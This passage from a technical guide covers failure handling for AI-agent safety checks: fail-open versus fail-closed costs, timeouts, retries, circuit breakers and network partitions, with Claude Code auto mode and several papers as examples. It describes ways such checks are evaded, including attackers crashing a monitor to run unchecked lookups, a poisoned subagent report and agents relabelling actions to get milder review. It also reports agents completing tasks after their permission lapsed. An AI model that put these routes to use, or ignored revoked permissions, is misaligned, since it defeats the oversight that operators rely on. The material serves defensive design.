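| Fail closed | $999 | $49.50 | $490 | about $1,539 |
| Action by action | $50 | $49.50 | $0.60 | about $100 |

Most of the losses from failing open come from refunds, while most of the losses from failing closed come from lookups. The cheaper setting therefore depends on the mix of calls that arrives during an outage, and a company that picks one global setting has to guess that mix. With 100 large refunds instead of ten, failing open would cost about $4,051 and failing closed about $1,984.

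Deciding action by action means choosing the smaller loss in each column, so it can't do worse than either global setting if the figures are right. Most of the disagreement is about whether a company can get the figures right.

A common argument for blocking rests on H being larger than C and leaves out q, the probability that a prompt is sensitive. Park and colleagues, for example, block prompts that lack a verdict because a leak of confidential data does more harm than an interruption. In their final test, about 40% of the prompts were sensitive, and at that rate blocking is the better choice whenever a leak is more than about 1.5 times as harmful as an interruption. If only one prompt in 10,000 were sensitive, a leak would have to be about 10,000 times as harmful. That might well be true of leaked customer records, but probably not of a leaked project name.

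### When an attacker causes the outage

Solving the inequality for q gives a break-even point. Running the call is cheaper only while

q < C / (H + C)

With the invented figures, the break-even point is about 2% for a lookup, 0.12% for the large refund and 94% for the suspension.

Suppose fraudsters disable the rule engine and then use the agent to collect customers' addresses, so that half of the lookups during the outage are theirs. With q at 0.5, running a lookup costs $25 on average and refusing it costs $0.50, so the shop should now hold lookups until the rule engine recovers. If it keeps using the old value of q, its 1,000 lookups will cost $25,000, compared with $500 for failing closed. The value of q therefore has to depend on how the check failed as well as on the action.

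The right choice for the $40 refund changes for the same reason. If H is $40 and C is $1, the break-even point is about 2.4%. In the earlier example of provoked failures, about one in 1,000 requests without a verdict were fraudulent when checks failed at random, and one in eleven when fraudsters made them fail, so the shop should pay the refund in the first case and hold it in the second. Running a suspension remains the better choice even if half of the theft reports are pranks, because it would cost $15 on average, while refusing it would cost $250.

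The shop can't measure q directly during an outage because the check that measures it is down. But it can watch for signs of an attack that don't take a model to detect, such as a high volume of calls. *ClawSentry* (2026), a security monitor for agents, raises its risk rating by default when an agent makes ten calls to one tool within five seconds or 60 calls in total within a minute. The shop could switch lookups from "run" to "hold" at a similar threshold.

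It could also let only the first 100 lookups in an outage run unchecked, which would limit the expected loss to $5,000 even if they all came from an attacker.

### What determines the harm and the cost

DataRobot's *How much guardrail does your AI agent need?*, a vendor's article for managers, suggests judging an agent by the data it can access, what it can write or trigger, the authority it works under, how reversible its actions are, and how far a failure can spread. These factors mostly affect H. The cost rule also depends on how urgent the action is and which other controls still work.

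Reversibility probably matters most. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for checking agents' actions, divides effects into reversible, irreversible and cascading ones. A deletion with a recovery period is reversible, a sent email is irreversible, and a cascading effect sets off further changes in connected systems. If the shop's refund tool also closes the order and cancels its warranty, H is larger than the $40.

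When Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a model scored the harm in each from 0 to 10 by its reversibility and reach. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Harm of at least level 7 that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A company could sort its own tools on a similar scale without estimating the monetary loss each could cause. However, the steps aren't equal, and the jump from 7 to 10 could multiply the loss by a thousand.

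A tool may need two rows in the table if some of the data it returns is more sensitive than the rest. A lookup that returns "your parcel is in Leeds" exposes very little, but the same tool might also return a home address, which is worth much more to a stalker than the $50 in the table. The shop needs a separate value of H for each kind of lookup, or a way to leave the address out.

The cost of waiting, C, depends on how urgent the action is and often grows while a call waits. A refund that arrives an hour late may cost the shop $5 in goodwill, while one that arrives a month late may lose it the customer. With q at 0.01 and H at $4,000, C would have to reach about $40 before paying without a check made sense. The shop should get a person to decide well before then.

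Remaining controls reduce the expected harm only by the share of bad actions they catch. Suppose the guard model is down but a staff member still reviews each large refund. If the reviewer catches 95% of the bad ones, the expected loss from continuing falls from $40 to $2, which is less than the $4.95 cost of holding. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers caught dangerous commands, the expected loss falls only to about $35. The reviewer would have to catch roughly 88% of bad refunds before continuing costs less than holding.

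### Responses between allow and deny

A working check can return more than a yes or a no, and so can a rule for handling failed checks. Errico defines five decisions: allow, deny, modify the action, ask a person, and defer. A check defers when it lacks the information to decide, for example when an agent starts replacing passwords outside the usual maintenance window and nothing in the session explains why.

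Responses such as holding a tool call or forwarding it to a person are also useful when a check is down, but in Errico's gateway design, every tool call fails if the gateway is unavailable. That is hard to avoid when the gateway has crashed, because nothing is left to hold or forward the call. A company that wants a response other than blocking needs an enforcement point that keeps running when the decision service stops.

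A hold suits actions that are dangerous to run but do little harm if delayed. Errico's specification requires the system to keep track of deferred actions and preserve their order relative to other operations. In the shop, if a refund is held, the message announcing it must wait too. Every hold also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when it passes. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code in auto mode tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, the terminal prompt waits two minutes for an answer. If none comes, Claude Code denies the command so that an unattended session can carry on with other work. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further deletions of this kind immediately.

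Another response is to narrow the call so it can do less harm. The shop's agent could look up only the order the customer is asking about and leave out the address. Errico suggests issuing the agent a credential for one specific operation instead of a standing credential with broad access. H may then be low enough for the call to run unchecked. But the code that narrows the call must not depend on the broken check, and it must change the call itself, because the model may not follow an instruction to be careful.

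When a check fails, a person can decide instead, but this takes staff time. Reviewing all 1,011 calls in the outage above would take about 17 hours at a minute each, and the reviewers would soon approve calls without reading them, as Anthropic's testers did after many prompts. Reviewing only the ten large refunds would take ten minutes.

Ending the session is the most drastic response because it stops every later call too. It makes sense if the agent keeps trying actions it can't get approved, or if the rest of the task depends on the blocked action. But it can leave a customer's order half changed, so the shop should first record what the agent has already done.

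### Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code, for example, a single classifier outage produces different responses for different actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules for particular actions. Most remaining file reads and project edits skip the classifier, but Claude Code checks with it about nearly everything else.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Error reference* explained that actions that skip the classifier keep working whenever it fails. Under the cost rule, H is low for an edit because, as Anthropic points out, users can review edits through version control, which records each change to a project. C is high because a coding agent that can't read or edit files can do almost nothing.

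Protected paths, which hold the project's version history, the user's shell settings and Claude Code's own configuration, are an exception. Edits there normally need the classifier's approval, even if the user has written a rule allowing them. This fits the reasoning about reversibility, because an agent that could rewrite the version history could destroy the record that makes its other edits easy to undo.

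If an action needs the classifier's review and the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code does not run the action. On many connections, Anthropic's server now does this review as part of the agent's ordinary requests. If the server's check times out, or its response is cut short or unreadable, Claude Code denies the action "rather than run it unreviewed".

The denial varies with the cause. Anthropic's current error documentation describes these cases:

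- If the classifier is overloaded, the agent usually retries after a few seconds. If retries keep failing, Anthropic's advice is to continue with read-only tasks and return to the blocked action later.
- If a conversation has grown too long for Claude Code's own classifier request and the software can't shorten it, a user who is present gets an ordinary permission prompt.
- If a separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request, the agent learns that this isn't a judgement about its action and that it should move on to other tasks, since a retry would fail in the same way.
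- If ten responses in a row get no verdict from the server, Claude Code stops the agent's turn.

Anthropic has softened one of these responses. In the earlier version, an unattended run aborted when the conversation grew too long for the classifier. Aborting also discarded work that didn't need the classifier. In the current version, the unchecked action doesn't run, but the agent continues with the rest of the task.

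Claude Code handles reports from subagents differently. A subagent is an agent that does part of a task for the main agent. When it finishes, the classifier normally reviews its work before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it.

This is a reasonable form of failing open, because discarding the report could waste hours of work and any later shell command from the main agent will still need its own verdict. However, file edits inside the project don't need a verdict. If a malicious web page has misled the subagent, the subagent's report could lead the main agent to make bad edits while the classifier is down, and the only protection would be a note that the main agent may ignore.

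The harm from a denial also depends on how long the outage lasts. Anthropic says that a wrong denial normally leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. That applies when the classifier is working and rejects one command. During an outage, every alternative that needs the classifier fails too, so C rises as the outage continues. Anthropic's published tests measured the classifier's verdicts, not how much work an outage stops or how often unreviewed edits do damage.

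### AuthGuard-R

*AuthGuard-R*, by Chepuri and Srivastava, applies the same idea to robots, which can hurt people by stopping as well as by moving. An operator signs a mission description that lists the permitted actions, objects and places. An authorisation gate compares every command with this description. If a delivery robot has a signed order to take medicine to room 101, a printed notice can't redirect it to room 103.

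The gate rejects an ordinary mission command if the signature is invalid, the mission has expired, its information about the robot's state is stale, or the policy check crashes. It returns a reason and may prompt the operator to clarify the command or sign a new one.

Chepuri and Srivastava accept that this makes the robot less available when the gate, the clock or the network is down, so they treat emergency safety separately from progress on the mission. The operator can authorise four kinds of action in advance: stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for human help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions on when each may run.

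Advance authorisation differs from failing open because someone has already judged the emergency action, without time pressure, and the robot only has to confirm that the conditions hold. The shop could likewise decide now that the agent may suspend an account for up to 24 hours without a live verdict, at most 20 times per outage, if the report comes from the account's registered email address. These limits would keep a prankster from locking out thousands of customers.

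The conditions matter because an attacker may want to trigger the emergency action. One of the attacks that Chepuri and Srivastava describe uses false warnings to keep a robot stopped or send it back to base. They also found that an early version of their own policy lacked the condition that the robot could return to base only when its battery was low, so the gate accepted an unwanted return. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same command.

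In 240 attack trials, two language models proposed 109 actions outside the signed mission, and the gate rejected them all. This is good evidence that the gate enforces its rules. But the gate was working throughout, and the prototype ran without a robot or a simulator, so the trials don't show whether the emergency actions would work after a crash.

### Guessed numbers

The cost rule needs only rough estimates of q, H and C when the two losses are far apart. In the table, the losses differ by a factor of about 20 for lookups, eight for the large refund and 800 for suspensions. The shop could underestimate the harm from a bad lookup tenfold and still reach the right decision. The refund decision is less secure, because it would reverse if the true H were a third of its estimate and the true C were three times its estimate.

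Companies can measure some of these quantities while their checks are working. The easiest source for q is the log of past refusals, but the log includes legitimate calls refused by mistake. Anthropic ran its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its own staff, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If the shop's check made mistakes at that rate and refused five lookups in every 1,000, about four of the five would be false alarms, and the true q would be about 0.001 instead of 0.005.

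People's decisions are a poor substitute for a log of verdicts. Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. They may reject so few prompts partly because they aren't paying attention.

An average also gives too little weight to rare disasters. If one bad lookup in 10,000 exposed the whole customer database, the shop could estimate H, but a small company might not survive the loss. The rule treats a certain loss of $1,000 and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million as equal, though most owners wouldn't. It is better to exclude such actions from the calculation and refuse them whenever the check returns no verdict. Errico's specification has a similar category of forbidden actions, such as deleting a live database, which the system blocks in every context.

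### Misclassified actions

A rule that lets lookups run unchecked is dangerous if the system mislabels other actions as lookups. Suppose some of the calls the shop treats as lookups are really $4,000 refunds. With the figures above, running all these calls unchecked stops being worthwhile once about 2.6% of them are refunds. An attacker who can choose the label can push the share much higher.

The label should therefore come from what the call does. *ClawSentry* sorts ordinary tools into four levels, from read-only to high-danger, but for tools that run shell commands it examines the command itself and its effects. Similarly, Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge the script itself when an agent writes one and then runs it. In AuthGuard-R, a separate component translates each command into a standard type before the system assesses its risk, so the language model can't get an easier check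 by describing the action in milder terms.

None of this is perfect. Anthropic warns that its check for deletions of critical folders covers only two deletion commands, so other approved commands can delete the same folders, and that it can miss some uses of those two. Labelling is easier for the shop because its agent has five known actions and no shell. The shop can fix the label for each tool in advance, read the refund amount from the call and refuse anything it doesn't recognise. An agent that writes and runs its own code will often make calls that have to be labelled "unknown", and most of those should wait.

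### Harmless calls that combine into harm

Calls that look harmless one at a time can do damage together. In Errico's main example, an agent is allowed to query the customer database and to email business partners, but a query followed by an email sends customers' personal data outside the company. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a system for controlling groups of agents, covers a harder version in which the data passes through intermediate steps or a second agent before it leaves.

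Both designs address this by keeping a record of the session. Errico's system records each action, its result and the sensitivity of the data, then uses that history to judge the next action. An agent that was allowed to email outsiders may lose that permission after it reads personal data.

During an outage, the shop can let lookups run unchecked and still get some protection by holding outgoing messages, because the agent then can't send the data it reads anywhere. The most important actions to hold are therefore those that send data or money out of the company. This doesn't help when the reading itself is harmful. Errico describes an agent that starts by preparing for a client meeting and, through a series of plausible steps, ends up reading confidential strategy documents. Every step is a read, so a rule that lets all reads continue would allow them all.

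Small actions can also add up through repetition. A hundred refunds of $40 cost as much as one of $4,000, and a rule that applies to each refund separately will allow them all. Capping the total the agent can refund during an outage prevents this, as long as the enforcement point keeps the running total itself.

The history can also be incomplete after the outage. If the failed check was the component that kept the history, it will have no record that the agent read personal data during the outage, so it may approve the email when it recovers. The enforcement point should keep its own list of unchecked calls and add them to the history before the held messages go out.

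### More settings to get wrong

The shop has five actions, four checks and five kinds of failure, or 100 combinations. People make mistakes in much shorter lists. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting shell commands run without a prompt. It found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. These users were probably tired of prompts and not thinking about security. A developer who is tired of outages could likewise mark every action "run".

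The best argument for a single setting that blocks everything is that it leaves less room for mistakes. Microsoft's toolkit has no option to fail open, so nobody can choose it accidentally. The missing battery condition in AuthGuard-R shows that even careful designers can leave gaps in a policy with only a few exceptions.

A company can reduce the danger by making refusal the default and listing only the exceptions. Most of the 100 combinations then need no entry, and an action someone forgot to list waits instead of running. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to base access on permission, and it still avoids most of the loss from a blanket refusal. In the shop's example, two exceptions, for lookups and suspensions, cut the loss from $1,539 to $100.

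The software can also override exceptions that are too broad. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules that would let an agent run arbitrary code, and it restores them when the user leaves that mode. An enforcement point could likewise reject "run" for any tool that moves money.

Some agents don't need the exceptions. If an agent only issues large refunds, every row of its table is "hold", and one global setting gives the same protection with less to maintain.

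## Timeouts: a check that answers late or never

Before a failure rule can apply, the enforcement point has to determine that a check has failed. If the check is slow, the only way to do this is to set a deadline and give up once it passes. Suppose the shop's guard model has been checking a $40 refund for two seconds. It may have crashed and will never answer, it may be working normally on a long email, or the request may be waiting behind others. It may also be about to deny the refund. The enforcement point can't tell these cases apart. *When Agents Diverge from Reality*, by the engineering blogger pravitech, recommends treating a timeout as "unknown" rather than as a failure, because it is only missing evidence.

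Timeouts can happen even when nothing is broken. If six calls reach Son's gateway together, the sixth waits for the other five and gets its verdict after about 2.1 seconds, so it misses a two-second deadline.

Timeouts can also affect mainly the suspicious calls. With a two-pass classifier like Claude Code's, a deadline between the passes would cut off only the calls the first pass had flagged. Suppose 1,000 requests for $40 refunds include ten fraudulent ones, and the first pass flags 50 requests, nine of them fraudulent. If the second pass misses the deadline, 18% of the requests without a verdict are fraudulent, compared with 1% of all requests. Because 18% is well above the break-even point of about 2.4% for this refund, the shop should hold these requests. A guard with two passes should therefore report the flag before the second pass starts.

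### How long checks take

A rule engine's response times vary little because it makes a short series of comparisons that each take about the same time on every call. Fokou (2026), in *Parallax*, timed a set of rules and a guard model in one system that checks agents' actions. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed a check that scans prompts for text patterns, and *Gate AI* (2026) timed a guard that examines some requests twice. The table gives their results in milliseconds, and those for the prompt filter described earlier. The last two columns show the times within which 95% and 99% of answers arrived.

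| Check | Median | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules (Fokou) | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Text patterns (*Autonomous Topology Mutation*) | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Two-step guard (*Gate AI*) | 53 | 571 | 612 |
| Guard model for prompts (Park and colleagues) | 669 | 2,397 | not given |
| Guard model for actions (Fokou) | 2,089 | 3,379 | 4,781 |

A slow answer takes about a tenth of a millisecond longer than a typical one for the text patterns and 2.7 seconds longer for Fokou's guard model.

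One reason is that a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so longer answers take longer. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compared two guard models on the same type of graphics processor. The one that gave reasons with its decision wrote 78 tokens on average and took 1.57 seconds, while the other wrote about three tokens and took 0.15 seconds. The models differ in other ways, but answer length probably explains much of the gap. Fokou's guard used Claude Haiku 4.5, and in *Held While Waiting* (2026) the same model took a median of 4.23 seconds when it could write up to 1,536 tokens.

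Longer inputs also slow the check, and strangers control part of the input. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard that writes a single token, so nearly all its running time goes to reading the prompt. A customer who pastes in a very long email can slow it down. Some requests also need extra work. In *Gate AI*, about 10% go through a second step. That test left out cold starts and sudden queues, so the slowest checks would take longer in practice.

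A company can remove some of the variation in how long a check takes by having the guard send its verdict before its explanation, as the guard in *Protect* (2025) does. The agent then doesn't have to wait for the explanation before acting.

### Choosing a deadline

*Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, explains how to set a deadline by choosing an acceptable share of false timeouts (calls abandoned although an answer was on its way) and then finding the matching cutoff in measured response times. If the shop accepts 1% false timeouts and its guard model's response times are like Fokou's, the deadline is about 4.8 seconds. For 0.1%, the deadline is the time within which 99.9% of answers arrive. Fokou's figures come from 73 calls, so the slowest 1% is a single call, and the shop would need thousands of its own measurements to set a deadline this way.

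The shop should measure the check's response time from the enforcement point, so that it includes network delay. An Amazon engineer describes a timeout of about 20 milliseconds that worked well except just after deployments, because it also covered setting up a new secure connection, which took longer than 20 milliseconds.

Very fast checks need deadlines well above their usual response time. If a rule engine nearly always answers within a millisecond, a one-millisecond deadline would turn a tiny network delay into a burst of timeouts. A 50-millisecond deadline avoids this, and no customer will notice the difference.

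The other limit is how long the action can wait. A customer in a chat might wait eight seconds for a small refund, so a 4.8-second deadline would fit. If the action can't wait that long, the shop has to accept more false timeouts or find a faster check. Copilot Studio's one-second limit, for instance, would cut off more than half of the answers from a guard as slow as Fokou's.

### Retrying within a time budget

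The enforcement point can safely retry a check that times out, but not a tool call that may already have made a payment. If 1% of checks time out and the attempts are independent, only 0.01% will time out twice in a row.

The enforcement point should wait before it asks again, and the wait should grow with each attempt. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the formula that its newest software libraries use:

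delay = random(0, 1) × min(20 s, base × 2ⁿ)

Here n is 0 for the first retry and 1 for the second. The base is 50 milliseconds for a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection, and one second if the service has reported too many requests. With the one-second base, the first delay is anywhere up to one second and the next anywhere up to two. The growing delay gives the service time to recover. The random factor spreads out the retries, so that 1,000 programs that failed together don't all retry together. By default, AWS stops after three attempts.

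Each action also needs a total time limit, because three attempts of 4.8 seconds each would keep the customer waiting more than 14 seconds. Suppose the limit for the $40 refund is eight seconds. The first attempt takes 4.8 seconds and the delay before the retry perhaps half a second, which leaves 2.7 seconds for the second attempt. Fokou's guard model answered half its calls within 2.1 seconds, so the second attempt has a better than even chance of finishing in time. But with this shorter deadline, the retry no longer removes 99% of the timeouts.

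Only one part of the system should retry. Amazon describes a chain of five services that call one another, each making up to three attempts. If the database at the end fails, it could receive 3⁵ = 243 times its normal load. In the shop, the agent, the enforcement point and the library that contacts the guard model could each make three attempts, sending the model 27 requests for one refund. Only the enforcement point should retry, and it should tell the agent that proposing the refund again won't help.

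### Why overload defeats retries

The 0.01% figure is correct only if a retry is as likely to succeed as any other call, and it is less likely to succeed when the check is overloaded. If a call that has timed out once has a 90% chance of timing out again, one retry reduces the failure rate only from 1% to 0.9%.

Retries can also keep the overload going. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a server that can handle ten requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Each request times out after nine seconds, and the sender retries up to three times. They raised the arrival rate to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds. The queue filled and was still full 600 seconds after the arrival rate returned to normal.

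The cause is the length of the queue. Once about 100 requests are waiting, a new one waits around ten seconds, which is longer than its timeout. The server then answers requests that have already timed out, while the senders submit them again. With three retries each, 9.5 new requests a second can become 38. When Alvaro and colleagues cut new arrivals to eight a second, the server recovered quickly.

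AWS limits this with a retry quota. Each program starts with 500 tokens, which here are counters. A retry after a temporary fault uses 14 tokens, which are returned if that retry succeeds, and a request that succeeds the first time adds one. In a complete outage, the program can retry 35 times before it has to stop. AWS says the quota starts to run down when about 22% of requests fail, which is consistent with each attempt failing independently. If every request that fails once also fails both retries, each failed request uses 28 tokens, and the quota starts to run down at a failure rate of about 3.4%. So the quota takes effect at a lower failure rate when failures cluster, which is when retries are least useful.

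### Circuit breakers

A retry quota still sends every first attempt to a check that may be dead, and each one waits for the full deadline. A circuit breaker avoids the wait. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states, named after the electrical device:

- **Closed:** requests go to the check as normal, and the breaker counts recent failures. Too many within a set period, such as ten in 30 seconds, open it.
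- **Open:** requests fail immediately without reaching the check. After a set time, the breaker becomes half-open.
- **Half-open:** a few trial requests go through. If they succeed, the breaker closes. If any fails, it opens again.

An open circuit breaker can return a default value to keep an application running. For a security check, that default must be "no verdict", so that the failure rule for each action still applies. A default of "allow" would make every action fail open.

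A breaker also lets an attack by one customer affect the others. If a fraudster sends enough long emails to make the guard model time out ten times, the breaker opens and honest customers' requests get no verdict either. The fraudster has then switched off the check for the whole shop if messages fail open, or stopped the shop from sending any if they wait. The shop can reduce the danger by limiting the length of the text it sends to the guard model and by requiring failures from more than one customer before the breaker opens.

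The Amazon Builders' Library favors a retry quota over breakers because breakers are hard to test and can slow recovery. A quota is probably enough for the shop's rule engine, since a failed attempt wastes only 50 milliseconds. A breaker is more useful for the guard model, where each failed attempt makes a customer wait nearly five seconds.

### Verdicts that arrive late

A check may keep running after the enforcement point stops waiting for it. Suppose the shop waits five seconds, sends a message unchecked, and receives a denial a tenth of a second later. The customer already has the message, and only holding it would have prevented this.

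In a narrower race, the denial arrives just before the tool starts, but another part of the program has already decided to run the call. To prevent this, the enforcement point needs one record for each pending call that can change only once, from "waiting" to either "running" or "closed". Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built such a ledger in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. If somebody withdraws permission before the ledger marks the call as ready to run, the call can't start. They raced the two events against each other 28,200 times, half of them with a variant of the design, and no withdrawn call ran. The bookkeeping took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

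Late approvals are dangerous too. If the $4,000 refund request expires at noon and a colleague then pays the customer by hand, an approval that arrives at 12:05 must not trigger a second payment. The enforcement point should discard any approval for a call it has already closed. It should keep late denials, because it can use them to cancel a call that is still waiting or to alert staff to undo one that has run. If two attempts at the same check return different verdicts, the denial should stand.

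This works only if each verdict applies to one specific call. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published security flaws in three agent products. In 12 of them, the product ran something the approval didn't cover, such as a different program from the one shown on the screen. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list, which is safe only while the list stays the same. OpenAI's toolkit matches them by the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, so an approval for $40 can't be used for $4,000.

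Identifiers don't stop the agent from asking twice. When Xu and colleagues left agents unsure whether a risky action had gone through, the agents proposed an equivalent call after 46% of timeouts. Those were tool timeouts, but an agent could easily do the same when a check is late. A staff member might then see two requests for one refund and approve both. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, limits each approval to one exact call and one use. That wouldn't help here because both approvals would be valid. The shop also needs to recognise the second request as a repeat and attach it to the first.

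### When nobody answers an approval request

A staff member who must approve a refund is also a check that can time out. *No Safe Words*, a personal blog post by mercurialsolo, recommends failing closed if nobody responds within a set number of minutes. That is right for the payment, but it doesn't specify what happens to the request.

If a reviewer doesn't answer, the shop should treat the request as undecided. Treating silence as approval would let a fraudster succeed by asking at night, when no staff are working, and treating it as a final denial could lose an honest customer $4,000 because the reviewer was briefly away. The shop should pass the request to a second person. If that person doesn't answer either, it should let the request expire unpaid and have someone contact the customer. As with software, it can base the deadline on how long staff normally take to answer, but it should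 count only working hours.

A held refund should also expire early if the facts behind it change. While it waits, the customer's bank may reverse the original payment, or the account's real owner may report it stolen. In the other five flaws Santos-Grueiro examined, an approval stayed valid after such a change. In one, a user approved a script, somebody rewrote it, and the agent ran the new version.

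The agent can't be relied on to detect such changes. Santos-Grueiro ran 36 tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed partway through without notice. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 without valid permission, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. The agents' own tools could have revealed the change in only 14 of the tasks, and in those GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead eight times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 nine times. When the models were notified of the change, the totals fell to one for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

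The enforcement point should therefore save the relevant facts with the request, such as the order's status and the amount already refunded, and check them again immediately before paying. If they have changed, the approval is no longer valid and staff must review the request again. Where one system grants approvals and another makes payments, Santos-Grueiro uses a single-use permit with an expiry time. An unused permit remains valid until it expires, even if the approval is withdrawn, so it should last minutes rather than days.

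### The shop's lookup and large refund

The limits below are invented, but they follow from the response times above and from how long each action can wait.

| | Look up an order | Refund $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for each attempt | Rule engine: 50 ms | Rule engine: 50 ms; guard model: 5 s; each staff member: 4 working hours |
| Retries | One | Two for each software check, then one every few minutes during the hold |
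| Total time budget | 200 ms | 8 working hours |
| Still no verdict | Run without showing the address, up to 100 lookups per outage | Expire unpaid, and have someone contact the customer |
| Late approval | Record it | Discard it |
| Late denial | Hold the session's outgoing messages and alert staff | Cancel the refund if it is still waiting |

If the guard model times out on the large refund, the request can still go to a staff member, with a note that the guard model hasn't responded. Meanwhile, the enforcement point keeps retrying the guard model, and it issues the refund only when every check has approved it and the order hasn't changed.

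## Network partitions: an agent cut off from its checks

A network partition is a communication failure that leaves machines running but unable to exchange messages. If one cuts the shop's agent off from its rule engine, retries fail until somebody repairs the link, which may take hours. Until then, the enforcement point can use only the information it already holds.

### What the CAP theorem says

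No design avoids this problem entirely. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that a web service can't guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved it, and engineers call the result the CAP theorem after the three initials. It uses strict definitions:

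- Consistency means that every operation appears to happen at a single instant, so a read that starts after a write has finished returns the new value or a later one.
- Availability means that every request to a working machine eventually gets a response.
- Partition tolerance means that the other two guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

To prove this, suppose the shop stores its refund limit on two machines and the link between them breaks. A manager lowers the limit from $100 to $25 on one machine. Availability requires this change to finish, even though no message about it can reach the other machine. The enforcement point then asks that other machine for the limit. The machine has received the same messages as if nobody had changed the limit, so it must answer $100, which is wrong. If it waits for the link to recover instead, it isn't available.

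The CAP theorem is narrower than its common summary, "pick two of three", suggests. It concerns a stored value that people read and change, and it forces a choice between consistency and availability only while messages are being lost. Gilbert and Lynch show that the conflict remains even if each machine has a clock. But if messages also arrive within a known time or not at all, a system can return current values while the network works and old ones only after it loses a message.

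The theorem also doesn't determine which guarantee to give up, so the shop can choose differently for each action. A lookup can go ahead under this morning's rules while a $4,000 refund waits. Often nobody has changed the rules and the old ones are still correct, but the enforcement point can't confirm that during the partition.

### Which messages still get through

| The agent can reach | Main danger |
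|---|---|
| The tool but not the decision service | A call runs without a verdict |
| The decision service but not the tool | A call sent just before the break may or may not have run |
| Neither | Protective actions can't run, and queued calls may run too late |
| The tool, but stop orders and withdrawn permissions don't arrive | Forbidden actions continue and nothing reports an error |

An agent that can reach neither its tools nor its checks does little damage during the partition, though it also can't take protective actions such as suspending a stolen account. The greater risk comes when the connection returns and the agent's queued calls all run under outdated approvals. If the agent can reach the payment system but not the rule engine, it could issue a refund unchecked, but the enforcement point can detect the missing verdict and apply a failure rule.

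An undelivered stop order is more dangerous because it produces no such signal. Suppose a manager withdraws the agent's permission to issue refunds, but the message never reaches the gateway that enforces permissions for the payment system. The gateway keeps approving refunds under the old permission, and everything looks normal to the agent.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, reproduced this failure with eight gateways and two receivers, each of which relayed permission withdrawals to four gateways. Both receivers stored and acknowledged a withdrawal, but the experimenters had blocked the link from one receiver to its gateways. Of 225 calls that should have failed, 112 ran, and the result was the same in all 30 repetitions. That share depends on how the experimenters distributed the calls, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. But the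 experiment shows that a receiver's acknowledgement is poor evidence that a withdrawal has taken effect.

They also withdrew permission from a live agent partway through ten file and database tasks, each run twice. When the withdrawal reached the gateways, they denied all 31 calls the agent then attempted. When it didn't reach them, 344 calls ran and made 145 changes.

Liu and colleagues recommend treating a withdrawal as complete only after every gateway has confirmed it and a separate record shows that no forbidden call took effect during a set period. The manager can then identify which gateways may still be running on old permissions, but can't stop them, because no message can reach a gateway that is cut off.

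The manager may also wrongly conclude from the status screen that a cut-off agent has stopped. Under *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting what agents are doing, each agent sends regular "heartbeat" messages. The server marks an agent "unreachable" after 2.5 intervals without one, or 25 seconds if the interval is ten seconds, which allows for one lost message and some delay. But "unreachable" describes only the agent's link to the server, so the agent may still be issuing refunds.

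### Signed rules and leases

A gateway can keep making decisions during a partition if it already holds a copy of the rules. A digital signature on the copy shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) uses signatures to let a gateway check an agent's permissions, and any withdrawals of those permissions the gateway has received, without contacting a central service. The guarantee covers only messages that have arrived. A signature on yesterday's rules stays valid after the shop changes them, so the shop also needs to limit the copy's age, as the section on stale policy discusses.

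Local checks also need reliable records. *AuthGuard-R* keeps a register of completed and withdrawn robot missions so that an attacker can't reuse an old signed order. If the system restores an earlier copy of the register after a crash, it could accept a used order again. The shop's one-time refund approvals have the same problem, so its gateway must record each use in storage that survives a restart.

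A lease puts a time limit on local decisions. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define it as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. They designed leases for computers that keep copies of shared files. In their example, a workstation gets a ten-second lease on a program file. It can use its own copy without asking the server until the lease expires, after which it must check first. While the lease lasts, anyone changing the file needs the leaseholder's approval. If the leaseholder is unreachable, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change.

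A lease works during a partition because the permission expires unless it is renewed, even if a stop order can't get through. Suppose the shop's head office lets a gateway issue $40 refunds for ten minutes at a time. The link breaks just after a renewal, and a manager withdraws the permission a moment later. If the gateway can issue at most two refunds a minute, it can issue 20 more, worth $800, before the lease expires and it must stop. Without the lease, it could continue until somebody repaired the link.

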